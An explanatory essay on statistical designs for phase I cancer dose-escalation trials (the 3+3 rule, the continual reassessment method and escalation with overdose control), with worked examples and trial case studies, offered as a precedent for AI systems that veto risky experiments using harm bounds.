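# Bayesian dose-escalation trials as a precedent for vetoing experiments with harm bounds

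## What is a dose-escalation trial, and why compare it with vetoing experiments?

A dose-escalation trial is usually the first test of a new cancer drug in people. The investigators give a low dose to a small group of patients, wait a few weeks to see who suffers serious side effects, and then decide whether the next group should get more, the same or less. The main purpose of these phase I trials is to choose a dose for the larger phase II trials, which look for an effect on the tumour. Since 1990, statisticians have proposed models that estimate the risk of each dose from the results so far, and some of these designs rule out doses that look too risky. Proposals for AI systems that choose or screen scientific experiments include a similar veto, and dose-escalation trials can show how such a veto works when its mistakes affect patients.

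*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical dose-escalation trial as enrolling tens of people, many of whom no longer respond to standard treatment. In other fields of medicine, healthy volunteers take the first doses, but many cancer drugs are too toxic to give them.

Too high a dose can injure or kill a patient, though the US National Cancer Institute puts deaths from the treatment itself at under 1 percent in two decades of the solid-tumour trials it sponsored. Too low a dose means that a patient who has run out of approved treatments spends some of the time left on a drug that has little chance of working. Response rates in phase I cancer trials are low overall. *Therapeutic outcome of early-phase clinical trials in multiple myeloma* reports that fewer than 5 percent of patients responded to treatment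 in the 1970s and 1980s, and gives estimates of 5 to 20 percent for the last two decades. An error in either direction also affects later trials, because they usually adopt the dose that the first trial recommends.

### What the trial is looking for

Researchers have traditionally used dose-escalation trials to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, traces this approach to chemotherapy drugs, whose effect rose steeply with dose and whose considerable toxicity was accepted by patients without alternatives. If benefit and harm both rise with dose, the highest tolerable dose is also the most effective one. That assumption is doubtful for many newer drugs, which act on a particular molecular pathway in the tumour, and a dose well below the tolerable maximum may work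 about as well.

Before the first patient enrols, the protocol defines "tolerable" by listing the side effects severe enough to count against a dose, called dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). Oncologists grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), and *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) gives grade 3 as the usual threshold, though real lists are more specific. The list in *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine* included a platelet count below 25,000, several degrees of high blood pressure, and a treatment delay of more than three weeks, but not severe fatigue. Investigators normally watch for DLTs only during the first treatment cycle, and they record each patient's result as yes or no.

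They must also set a target toxicity rate, which is the share of patients with a DLT that the trial tolerates, usually 20 to 33 percent. In *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) note that some trials have gone as high as 40 percent. The choice depends on the disease, the alternative treatments and which side effects count as DLTs.

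The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) follows from the target. It is the dose d at which

Probability(DLT | dose = d) = target toxicity rate,

or, since a trial tests only a handful of doses, the tested dose that comes closest. An overdose is then any dose above the MTD, and an underdose any dose below it. Some papers are more lenient and speak of an overdose only when the DLT rate lies above a stated range, say above 30 percent for a target of 25. Either way the word describes the dose. A patient can receive an overdose and feel fine.

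*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* points out that in North America the MTD is the dose recommended for phase II, whereas elsewhere it often means the next level up, which proved too toxic. Only the North American meaning fits the equation.

### Starting dose, dose levels and cohorts

Investigators calculate the first dose from animal studies. According to FDA's *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), an internationally agreed guideline, a common choice for small-molecule drugs is one tenth of the dose that causes severe toxicity in 10 percent of rodents. If a non-rodent species is the better model, they use one sixth of the highest dose that caused no death, life-threatening toxicity or irreversible damage. They then convert the result to a human dose, usually by body surface area. The highest dose tested in animals does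 not generally limit how much patients can be given.

Investigators choose a series of dose levels above the starting dose, with large percentage increases at first and smaller ones later. Many protocols call this spacing a "modified Fibonacci sequence". In *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, Penel and Kramar (2012) checked 81 trials that used the phrase. They found that the second level was typically double the first, the third was half again as high as the second, and later levels rose by about a third each time, but individual trials differed greatly from this pattern. The median number of levels tested was five. The S9 guideline advises smaller increases when toxicity rose steeply with dose in animals.

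A cohort is the group of patients, often three, who receive the same dose before the next decision. Wheeler and colleagues report that cohorts of one give better statistical performance, because every patient's result can inform the next dose, but take longer. Larger cohorts also expose several people at once to a dose nobody has taken before. Two phase I disasters, with the antibody TGN1412 and the enzyme inhibitor BIA 10-2474, made regulators wary of simultaneous dosing, and investigators may now have to observe the first patient in a cohort before dosing the others.

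### The 3+3 design

The traditional way of climbing the ladder is a counting rule, the 3+3 design. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to the proceedings of a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none has a DLT, move up a level and start again with three new patients.
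3. If one has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. Move up if none of the three new patients has a DLT; otherwise stop.
4. If two or three of the first three have a DLT, stop.

When the trial stops, the investigators usually declare the next lower dose to be the MTD. Many versions first require that six patients have received that dose and at most one has had a DLT.

The rule needs no computer or statistician, which probably explains much of its success. Statisticians dislike it for two main reasons. The first is that each decision uses only the results at the current dose. If a patient at the third level had a DLT and the trial moved on, that event doesn't affect the decision at the fourth, although a drug that is somewhat toxic at one dose is likely to be more toxic at the next. The second is that results at a single dose are very weak evidence. Jaki and colleagues calculate that one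 DLT in three patients gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of 0.8 to 90.6 percent, and that two in six still gives an interval of 4.3 to 77.7 percent.

The other complaint is that the rule has no stated target. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, calls it a rule without a model, and its users never enter an acceptable DLT rate. A trial that could accept 33 percent would follow the same steps as one that should accept only 15 percent. The rule still has an implicit target, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put at about 20 percent, or 17 percent for the version that can return to a lower dose.

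How loosely the rule holds to that figure follows from simple algebra. Let p be the true DLT rate at the current dose. The trial moves up if three patients in a row have no DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³, or if exactly one of the first three has a DLT and the next three have none, which has probability 3p(1 − p)⁵. Adding the two gives the chance of escalating:

| True DLT rate at the current dose | Chance that 3+3 moves to a higher dose |
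|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

At a dose that harms 40 percent of patients, the 3+3 rule gives the next cohort a higher dose almost a third of the time. It also stops too early. If a drug has five low dose levels, each with a DLT rate of 10 percent, a trial has about a 91 percent chance of passing each level and about a 61 percent chance (0.91^5) of passing all five. Roughly four trials in ten would therefore end before reaching a dose of any interest. Jaki and colleagues cite an estimate that 35 percent of patients in 3+3 trials receive the best dose, compared with 55 percent under Bayesian designs.

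Even so, about 74 percent of the 2020–2022 trials that Li and colleagues reviewed used the 3+3 rule, and about 10 percent used a model. The proportions are nearly reversed in the research literature. Of the new designs catalogued in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026), more than 60 percent use models and less than 10 percent use counting rules.

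### Prior and posterior

Most of the model-based alternatives are Bayesian, meaning they assign probabilities to hypotheses about the drug and revise them as results arrive. The probabilities before the trial's data are called the prior. Bayes' theorem gives the revised probabilities, called the posterior, by weighting each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the results. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) defines these terms the same way and lists dose-finding in oncology among the uses of Bayesian methods.

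As a toy example, suppose the DLT rate at some dose is either 10 percent or 40 percent, and the investigators give each possibility a prior probability of one half. They treat three patients and see one DLT. That result has probability 0.243 if the true rate is 10 percent and 0.432 if it is 40 percent. The posterior probability that the rate is 40 percent is therefore 0.432 / (0.243 + 0.432), or 64 percent. If none of the three patients had had a DLT, that probability would have fallen to 23 percent.

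Real designs use a curve relating dose to the rate of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) instead of two hypotheses, so a result at one dose changes the probabilities at all the others. The continual reassessment method gives patients the dose whose estimated DLT risk is closest to the target. Escalation with overdose control limits the posterior probability that the next dose is above the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

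### The comparison with vetoing experiments

A system that screens proposed experiments would face much the same decision. It would estimate each proposal's chance of harm from limited data and some set of hypotheses, and reject the proposal if that estimate, or an upper limit on it (a harm bound), were too high. But a rejected experiment yields no data, and those data might have shown that it was safe. Investigators in dose-escalation trials have made such decisions about people for over three decades with statistical models, and for longer with counting rules. They have published records of what they decided and what happened to the patients. It is hard to think of another field in which people have used an explicit probabilistic veto this often when lives were at risk.

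Vetoing experiments is only partly like running a dose-escalation trial. Doses have a natural order, so a trial can start low and work up towards dangerous doses, but proposed experiments often have no such order. A trial also expects some harm. If its target DLT rate is 25 percent, it would move up from a dose that never causes a DLT. Nobody would screen for catastrophic experiments with a target like that. The two are most alike in having to act on a probability computed from very little data, and it matters a great deal which probability one means.

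### Three quantities that are easily confused

The toy case, with a target of 25 percent, shows how the estimated DLT risk differs from the probability of an overdose. Before any patient is treated, the chance that the next patient has a DLT is the average of 10 and 40 percent, which is 25 percent, exactly the target. Yet the probability that the dose is an overdose, with a true rate above the target, is 50 percent. The dose is ideal under a design that uses only the estimated DLT risk, but a design with an overdose cap, often set at 25 percent, would rule it out. After one DLT in three patients, the estimated DLT risk rises only to 29 percent, while the overdose probability rises to 64 percent.

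The average risk of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and the probability of an overdose can rise at very different rates as the dose increases. Jaki and colleagues give a table of posterior probabilities for a hypothetical trial with nine doses and a target DLT risk of 25 percent. Between the seventh and eighth doses, the average DLT risk implied by their figures rises from about 24 to 33 percent, while the probability of an overdose rises from 10 to 45 percent.

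The share of patients actually overdosed depends on the drug's true DLT rates, not on anyone's estimate of them. If the true rate in the toy case is 40 percent, every patient at that dose is overdosed, though about six in ten will have no DLT. If it is 10 percent, no patient is overdosed, though about one in ten will still have a DLT. A 25 percent cap on the overdose probability keeps the average share overdosed across many trials to a quarter or less, provided the model is right and the prior fairly describes the drugs that come to trial. In a single trial of an unexpectedly toxic drug, the share can be far higher. Statisticians can count the share exactly only in simulations, where they choose the true rates. In a real trial, they have to judge it against an MTD estimated from the same few patients.

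## How does the continual reassessment method choose the next dose?

In *Continual reassessment method* (1990), O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the closest-to-target design now known as the CRM. They wanted to reconcile the needs of a dose-finding experiment with the ethics of ordinary medicine, where patients expect a doctor to give them whatever looks best on current evidence. Under the CRM, each patient gets the dose that the investigators would name as the MTD if the trial had ended just before that patient arrived.

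Critics faulted older designs for undertreating patients as well as for excessive toxicity. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) argue in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* that these designs treat more patients than necessary at the wrong dose, which is usually too low to help. The CRM was meant to get patients to a useful dose quickly.

The original CRM chooses the dose whose estimated risk of toxicity is closest to a target, and it does not cap the probability of an overdose. If the target is 30 percent, it chooses a dose with an estimated risk of 34 percent over one with 24 percent, however uncertain the 34 percent estimate is.

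### The algorithm

Before the trial, the investigators guess the DLT rate at each dose. These guesses are the skeleton. The model then bends the whole skeleton up or down with a single unknown number, a. In the simplest version, the power model,

risk at dose i = (skeleton value at dose i)^a.

Skeleton values lie between 0 and 1, so a value of a below 1 raises every risk and a value above 1 lowers every risk. At a = 1, each risk equals its skeleton value. The 1990 paper used a hyperbolic tangent formula, but Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013), in *bcrm*, note that it is equivalent to the power model with the doses relabelled. The calculation doesn't use the doses in milligrams.

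A trial then runs as follows:

1. Choose a target, a skeleton and a prior for a.
2. Treat a patient or a cohort and record who has a DLT.
3. For each value of a, work out how probable the results so far would be. If y patients out of n had a DLT at a dose with skeleton value p, that dose contributes a factor of (p^a)^y × (1 − p^a)^(n − y). The product over all doses is the likelihood.
4. Combine the prior and the likelihood by Bayes' theorem to get the posterior for a.
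5. Average the risk at each dose over the posterior, and give the next cohort the dose whose average is closest to the target.
6. Repeat until the trial stops. The dose that the next patient would have received is the estimated MTD.

In the 1990 version, the first patient got the dose whose guessed risk was closest to the target. Many later trials started lower, often at the lowest dose.

### A worked example

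Sweeting and colleagues describe a fictitious trial with seven doses, a target of 30 percent and a skeleton of 5, 10, 20, 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, each with a prior probability of one third. If a is 0.5, the drug is far more toxic than the investigators guessed, and dose 2 is closest to the target. If a is 2, even the top dose has a risk of only 20 percent.

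| Dose | Risk if a = 0.5 | Risk if a = 1 | Risk if a = 2 | Average before any data | Average after three patients without a DLT at dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.25% | 9% | 6% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | 45% | 20% | 4% | 23% | 18% |
| 4 | 55% | 30% | 9% | 31% | 26% |
| 5 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 35% | 30% |
| 6 | 63% | 40% | 16% | 40% | 34% |
| 7 | 67% | 45% | 20% | 44% | 39% |

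Before any data, the CRM picks dose 4, with an average risk of about 31 percent. Suppose the investigators are more cautious and start three patients at dose 1, and none of them has a DLT. The probability of that result is 0.47 if a is 0.5, 0.86 if a is 1 and 0.99 if a is 2. Dividing each figure by their sum gives posterior weights of about 0.20, 0.37 and 0.43. The average risk at dose 5 is then

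0.20 × 59% + 0.37 × 35% + 0.43 × 12% ≈ 30%,

and the CRM picks dose 5. Three uneventful patients at the lowest dose would justify a jump of four levels, past three doses that nobody has taken.

Those three patients provide little evidence for the jump. The model already favoured dose 4 before anyone had taken the drug, so their results moved the choice by only one level, and the other three levels came from the skeleton and the prior. A clean result at dose 1 would also occur almost half the time with the most toxic version of the drug. Dose 5 is on target on average, but it is above the target if a is 0.5 or 1, and those two values still have a combined weight of 57 percent.

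Wheeler and colleagues mention a more conservative rule, which picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target but not above it. In this example the rule would give dose 4, but it still limits only the average risk.

### The same jump in a real trial

The 1990 version also used a shortcut to save computing time. As O'Quigley and Conaway explain, it averaged a and put that average into the curve, instead of averaging the risks. This can change the dose considerably. Suppose the three values of a in the example are replaced with the exponential prior from 1990, which has a mean of 1 and covers every positive number. After the same three patients, averaging the risks still leads to dose 5. But the average of a is now about 1.5, and at that value even the top dose has a risk of only 30 percent, so the shortcut would move the next cohort from dose 1 to dose 7.

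*A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* (Lévy, Zohar and colleagues, 2006) reports a very similar case in a French leukaemia trial. The trial had five doses, a target DLT risk of 33 percent and a skeleton of 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 percent. The first three patients took the lowest dose without a DLT. The estimated risk at the highest dose fell to 11 percent, which was still the closest to 33, so the model recommended it for the next cohort.

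The investigators refused "for ethical reasons" and gave the third dose. One of the three patients had a DLT, a coma caused by very high blood sugar. The model then recommended the fourth dose for every remaining cohort. Four of the twelve patients who took it had a DLT, and the investigators declared it the MTD, with an estimated risk of 36 percent. By then the model's estimate for the highest dose was 53 percent. Nobody took that dose, so this estimate is also an extrapolation, but it suggests the investigators were right to refuse.

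The low figure of 11 percent depended heavily on technical choices. According to Wheeler and colleagues, the trial used a one-parameter logistic curve with a fixed constant of 3 and an exponential prior. With those settings, the shortcut gives the published 11 percent, while averaging the risks gives roughly 28 percent. Brock (2023), in *CRM Case Study 1*, reanalysed the trial with a constant of 1 and estimated the risk at 41 percent for the highest dose and 27 percent for the fourth, making the fourth closest to the target. Data from the same three patients can therefore produce very different estimates for a dose four levels above the one they took.

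The method can skip a dose after a single patient. In an example from *Continual Reassessment Method* (Mander, 2011), the first patient has no DLT at the first of six doses, so the second patient gets the third dose, which was the target dose in the skeleton.

### Why one parameter was thought enough

The power model describes an unknown drug with one number, a. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher argued that the shape of the dose-toxicity curve is of little interest in these trials. The investigators want to find one dose, so the curve only has to be about right near that dose. For any single dose, some value of a matches the true risk. If the true rate at dose 4 in the example is 15 percent, a = ln 0.15 / ln 0.30, or about 1.58, reproduces it exactly. The same value may give badly wrong risks at doses 1 and 7 without affecting the final recommendation.

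O'Quigley and Conaway illustrate this with a trial of six doses and a target of 20 percent. The true DLT rates were 3, 22, 45, 60, 80 and 95 percent. After nine patients, the fitted curve gave 10, 15, 32, 47, 65 and 78 percent, which was too low at five of the six doses. Dose 2 was still the closest to the target on both the fitted and the true rates, and the remaining seven patients all received it. The final estimate of its DLT rate was 21 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 39 percent.

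Another argument for a one-parameter model is that once a trial has settled on one dose, new patients provide information only about the DLT rate at that dose. O'Quigley and Conaway point out that a two-parameter logistic curve can match that one rate in infinitely many ways, so its estimates may become erratic as the influence of the prior fades. Other statisticians prefer two parameters because they want a realistic picture of the whole range of doses. According to Wheeler and colleagues, a one-parameter model tends to give faster escalation and a more efficient trial but exposes patients to a higher risk of DLTs.

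Defenders of the one-parameter model argue that the curve only has to fit locally. This is convincing for the end of a trial, when most patients receive doses near the MTD, but much weaker for the start. In the worked example, all the data come from dose 1 and the decision concerns dose 5, so the curve has to be accurate far from any dose that patients have received.

### What the skeleton controls

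The skeleton determines how the risks at different doses change together. Changing the parameter a raises or lowers all of them, but some patterns of risk don't match any value of a.

Yin and Yuan (2009), in *Bayesian Model Averaging Continual Reassessment Method in Phase I Clinical Trials*, measured how much the choice of skeleton matters. They simulated trials with eight doses, 30 patients and a target of 30 percent, and ran each scenario 10,000 times with each of four skeletons. One skeleton rose from 1 percent at the lowest dose to 30 percent at the highest, while another rose from 10 to 80 percent. The table gives the share of trials that found the right dose in the two scenarios where the skeleton mattered most.

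| Skeleton | True risk is 30% at dose 7 and 50% at dose 8 | True risk is 10% at dose 7 and 30% at dose 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 31% | 91% |
| Steep | 59% | 47% |
| Weighted average of all four | 52% | 75% |

In the first scenario, 57 percent of trials with the gentle skeleton recommended dose 8, where half of all patients would have a DLT. The gentle skeleton has risks of 26 percent at dose 7 and 30 percent at dose 8. The value of a that gives dose 7 its correct risk of 30 percent gives dose 8 only 34 percent, so the model cannot represent the true rise from 30 to 50 percent. The steep skeleton has 70 and 80 percent at those doses, and the same calculation gives dose 8 a risk of 47 percent, close to the true 50 percent.

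Investigators can't know beforehand which scenario they are in, so Yin and Yuan ran all the skeletons in parallel and gave more weight to those that predicted the results better. In both scenarios, this did worse than the best skeleton but much better than the worst. The choice of skeleton mattered less in most of their other scenarios, and they call the original CRM quite robust in general.

If clinicians have no firm guesses, they can use a method described by Wheeler and colleagues to calculate a skeleton from the target and a range of DLT rates they would accept at the MTD, such as 20 to 30 percent.

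### What the prior controls

The prior for the parameter a expresses how much the investigators trust the skeleton, and therefore how much evidence it takes to move the curve. Sweeting and colleagues compared two priors in the seven-dose trial, both with a mean of 1, which centred them on the skeleton. The broad prior had a variance of 1, and the narrow one had a variance of 0.05, which corresponds to being 95 percent sure that the risk at dose 4 is no higher than 45 percent.

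In simulations, the narrow prior looked better. When the skeleton was exactly right, 92 percent of trials with the narrow prior recommended a dose with a true risk between 20 and 40 percent, compared with 74 percent of trials with the broad one. When the drug was a fifth more toxic than expected at every dose, the narrow prior reduced the share of patients at doses with a risk above 40 percent from 19 to 11 percent. But all five scenarios were fairly close to the skeleton, which favors the narrow prior because it keeps the risk estimates near the skeleton.

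Sweeting and colleagues then tested both versions on trials that started badly. After one DLT in three patients at the lowest dose, both versions moved up. After two DLTs in three, the broad prior kept the trial at dose 1, while the narrow prior still moved it to dose 2. The worst case had one DLT in three patients at dose 1, followed by three in three at dose 2. The broad prior sent the trial back to dose 1. With the narrow prior, the design recommended dose 3 after four DLTs in six patients.

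The three-value prior in the worked example limits the effect of the data even more. Suppose that all three patients at dose 1 have a DLT. The posterior probability that a is 0.5 rises to 99 percent, but the risk at dose 1 under that hypothesis is only 22 percent. The average risk at dose 2 is about 31 percent, so the CRM would raise the dose after three DLTs in three patients. No result can raise the estimated risk above the risk under the worst hypothesis in the prior. A continuous prior avoids this extreme because it allows a to be close to 0, which makes the risk close to 100 percent.

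Each value of a makes one of the doses the closest to the target, so a prior for a also implies a prior for the MTD. O'Quigley and Conaway suggest choosing the prior for a with this in mind. With six doses, investigators might give the lowest a 5 percent chance of being the MTD and each of the others 19 percent, which steers the trial away from the lowest dose unless the data strongly support it. O'Quigley and Conaway also warn that the exponential prior, proposed in 1990 for simple trials with no more than six doses, has led to "alarming" behaviour in more complicated ones.

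### When the trial stops

The original method ran to a fixed sample size, which Mander puts at 20 to 30 patients. Brock notes in *Continual Reassessment Method*, a guide to CRM software, that the method has no stopping rule of its own and treats every dose as admissible. If even the lowest dose is far too toxic, the CRM keeps giving it because its toxicity is still the closest to the target.

Investigators therefore add a safety rule. A common one stops the trial if the posterior probability that the lowest dose's toxicity risk is above the target exceeds 90 percent. This rule uses a probability of overdose, but only for one dose and only when there is little doubt. Yin and Yuan included it in a scenario where every dose was too toxic, with true risks from 40 to 99 percent and a target of 30 percent. Between 54 and 61 percent of the trials stopped early, depending on the skeleton, and the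 rest recommended a dose.

Other rules stop a trial when more patients seem unlikely to change the answer. A rule can require the estimate to reach a set precision, but that can take more patients than most trials have. Sweeting and colleagues tested a rule that stopped a trial once the 95 percent interval for the risk at the recommended dose lay between 15 and 45 percent. With a maximum of 42 patients, trials still needed 40.7 on average. The French leukaemia trial stopped after 18 patients because three more would probably have changed the estimated risk at the MTD by less than 5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for that risk still ran from 16 to 59 percent.

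## How does overdose control cap the risk of the next dose?

In *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which, unlike the CRM, accounts for uncertainty in its risk estimates. EWOC approaches the MTD as fast as possible while keeping the predicted share of patients who receive an overdose within a chosen limit. This overdose cap, which EWOC papers call the feasibility bound, is usually 25 percent.

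### From a risk curve to a distribution of the MTD

EWOC assumes a logistic curve with two unknown parameters. Statisticians usually write these as an intercept and a slope, which mean little to a clinician. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, explain that EWOC replaces them with the MTD and the DLT risk at the starting dose. These two numbers determine the whole curve, because the risk must equal the stated value at the starting dose and the target rate at the MTD.

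A trial then runs as follows:

1. Choose a target, a cap, and the lowest and highest doses that the trial may use.
2. Choose a prior. The original version treats every MTD between the lowest and highest dose as equally likely, and every DLT risk at the lowest dose between zero and the target as equally likely.
3. Give the first patient the lowest dose. If that patient has a DLT, stop the trial.
4. Otherwise, use Bayes' theorem to work out the posterior distribution of the MTD.
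5. Find the dose that has a posterior probability of exactly 25 percent of being above the MTD. This is the 25th percentile of the distribution. Give it to the next patient.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the planned number of patients has taken the drug.

The investigators may treat patients in cohorts instead of one at a time. In simulations by Tighiouart and Rogatko (2012), cohorts of three were as safe as cohorts of one.

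Most trials have only a few fixed dose levels, so they can rarely give the dose at the exact percentile. The strict solution is to round down. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* cites a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib in which Nishio and colleagues gave the largest dose whose overdose probability was below 25 percent. Less strictly, Tighiouart and Rogatko let investigators set small tolerances. The simulations in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) use the dose level nearest the percentile, even if it is higher and so breaks the cap.

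The original prior assumes that the MTD is no lower than the lowest dose. The lowest dose therefore has zero probability of being an overdose, however many DLTs occur, so the cap can't veto it. The only protection is the separate rule about the first patient. The same prior also slows escalation when the drug is safer than expected, and a trial can't reach an MTD above the highest dose it allowed for. Tighiouart, Rogatko and Babb later removed this upper limit.

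Defenders of the CRM argued that one parameter was enough. Tighiouart and Rogatko also offer a one-parameter version of EWOC, for clinicians who are confident they know the risk at the starting dose. In more than ten years of designing trials, they never worked with clinicians who chose it.

### One simulated trial, patient by patient

In *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, Wheeler (2016) simulated a trial based on the original EWOC paper's trial of the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil with two other drugs. Doses could range from 140 to 425 mg/m² (milligrams per square metre of body surface), the target was one in three, and the cap was 25 percent. Wheeler set the true MTD at 300 mg/m² and the true DLT risk at the lowest dose at 8 percent.

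The first patient took 140 without a DLT, and the second got 211, a dose 50 percent higher. The second dose comes entirely from the prior, since it lies a quarter of the way up the range (140 + 0.25 × 285 ≈ 211). The first patient's result bears only on the risk at the lowest dose, and under the prior, that risk is unrelated to the MTD. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander remark that clinicians may consider such a step too large so early in a trial.

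After that the steps became smaller, to 243, 261, 276 and so on. Nobody had a DLT until the eleventh patient, who took 336. The dose then dropped to 320. With a fixed cap, the dose always drops after a DLT, because a DLT makes low values of the MTD more probable and moves the 25th percentile down. Tighiouart and Rogatko proved that EWOC with a fixed cap never raises the dose straight after a DLT and never lowers it straight after a patient without one.

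Nine of the 40 patients, or 22.5 percent, received more than the true MTD, so the share of overdoses stayed below the cap. All nine were between the eighth and the seventeenth patient, and the highest dose they received had a true DLT risk of about 43 percent. The trial then had bad luck and ended with 17 DLTs, although the true risks at the doses given add up to only about 10. Every patient from the eighteenth onwards was underdosed. The last one received 214, far from the right dose, where the true risk was about 16 percent, half the target.

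### Why a 25 percent cap means a price of three to one

The 25th percentile is also the answer to a question about costs. Suppose each milligram below the MTD costs a patient 1 unit and each milligram above it costs 3. Let q be the posterior probability that the planned dose is already above the MTD. Raising the dose by one milligram saves 1 unit if the dose is still too low and costs 3 units if it is too high, so the increase is worthwhile as long as

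1 × (1 − q) > 3 × q,

which holds until q reaches 25 percent. For a cap α, the price of overshooting relative to undershooting is (1 − α)/α. A 10 percent cap implies a ratio of nine to one, and a 50 percent cap treats both errors alike. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that investigators could choose their cap by thinking about this ratio.

The cap and the target toxicity rate are separate choices. In a trial with a 20 percent target and a 40 percent cap, the next dose can have up to a 40 percent probability of being above the one where 20 percent of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). This doesn't mean that DLTs are acceptable in 40 percent of patients.

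According to *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control* (Zhang, Chiang and Wang, 2021), the CRM tends to give the median of the posterior distribution of the MTD, so it behaves roughly like EWOC with a 50 percent cap. The two differ because the CRM measures distance from the target in DLT risk, while EWOC measures it in dose.

Zacks, Rogatko and Babb proved, for a one-parameter version of EWOC, that no other sequence of doses within the cap has a lower expected amount of underdosing. This makes sense because EWOC gives every patient the highest dose the cap allows.

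The loss function penalizes larger overdoses more, yet the chosen dose depends only on the probability that the MTD lies above or below it. If there is a 25 percent probability that the MTD is below 211, EWOC selects 211 whether that 25 percent is concentrated at 205 or at 140. The penalty also depends on the size of the overdose, not the injury it causes, so an excess of 50 mg/m² is penalized equally whether toxicity rises gradually or steeply with dose.

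### What the cap guarantees

*GUIP1*, which describes software for dose-escalation trials, states the usual guarantee that the expected proportion of patients who receive an overdose does not exceed the cap. This follows from the cap on each dose. Given the data available when a patient is treated, the probability that the patient's dose is an overdose is at most 25 percent. Expected values add even when the doses depend on one another, so the expected number of overdoses among 40 patients is at most 10.

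Individual trials can still differ widely from this average. If the expected share is 25 percent, half of all trials could overdose half of their patients, provided the other trials overdosed nobody. A contributor named James made a similar complaint on a pharmacology mailing list in 1999, calling the title of the EWOC paper slightly misleading because the new loss function "can never actually CONTROL whether or not you overdose".

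Babb and colleagues tested EWOC in simulations against a variant of the CRM, four up-and-down designs (which move up or down by simple rules) and two stochastic approximation methods (which adjust the dose in steps by a formula). EWOC overdosed a smaller share of patients than the CRM, caused fewer DLTs and estimated the MTD about as accurately. Compared with the six designs without a model, it treated fewer patients at doses that were far too low or severely toxic, and more at the best doses.

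Later simulations by Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, also based on the 5-fluorouracil trial, show how far a single drug can depart from the average. The simulations compared a fixed 25 percent cap with several caps that loosen during the trial, using 1,000 trials of 40 patients in each of ten scenarios. With six dose levels, the fixed cap gave the fewest overdoses, but it also treated the fewest patients at the MTD in eight of the ten scenarios. In the other two, the lowest level was the MTD, and the fixed cap treated the most patients at that level, 66 and 40 percent. Every other level in those two scenarios was above the MTD, so even with the 25 percent cap, about 34 and 60 percent of patients must have received an overdose.

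The calculations were correct, but the drug was more toxic than the prior implied, and rounding to the nearest dose level sometimes raised the dose. Many of the overdoses in the 60 percent scenario were slight, since the second level had a DLT risk of 36 percent against a target of 33. Still, investigators would have been badly wrong to read the cap as a limit on overdoses in their own trial.

The guarantee also depends on the right model, because a cap computed for the average patient can't protect a group that the model doesn't distinguish. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of ABR-217620, an engineered protein that directs the immune system at tumours, with a target of 20 percent and a cap that began at 25 percent and later rose. The model adjusted the dose for each patient's existing antibodies against the drug, but not for the type of cancer. Six of 39 patients had a DLT, or 15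 percent, which is below the target. But four of those six were among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, a rate of 36 percent. Only two of the 28 patients with lung or pancreatic cancer had one, and Tighiouart and Rogatko concluded that this group had received too little of the drug. The numbers are small, and when they added cancer type to the model, the 95 percent interval for its effect included zero.

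### The cap in the three-hypothesis example

In the seven-dose CRM example, which has a target of 30 percent, the doses that count as overdoses depend on which of three values a takes. If a is 0.5, the most toxic case, doses 2 through 7 are overdoses. If a is 1, doses 5 through 7 are overdoses. If a is 2, the mildest case, none are. A dose's overdose probability is the total probability of the values of a for which that dose is too high.

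| Dose | Overdose probability before any data | Overdose probability after three patients without a DLT at dose 1 | Average risk after those three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| 6 | 67% | 57% | 34% |
| 7 | 67% | 57% | 39% |

Before the trial has any data, a 25 percent cap on the probability of overdose allows only dose 1, although the continual reassessment method (CRM) would select dose 4. After three patients without a dose-limiting toxicity, the CRM would select dose 5. The cap vetoes dose 5 because it is more likely than not to be an overdose, but allows dose 4.

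That is still a jump of three levels. Doses 2, 3 and 4 all have a 20 percent overdose probability because a single hypothesis makes all of them too toxic. Under that hypothesis, their DLT risks are 32, 45 and 55 percent. The cap does not distinguish between a dose that might barely exceed the target and one that might harm more than half of the patients. This would be true even if the toxic hypothesis meant certain death. Investigators usually add a rule against skipping levels, which would limit the next cohort to dose 2.

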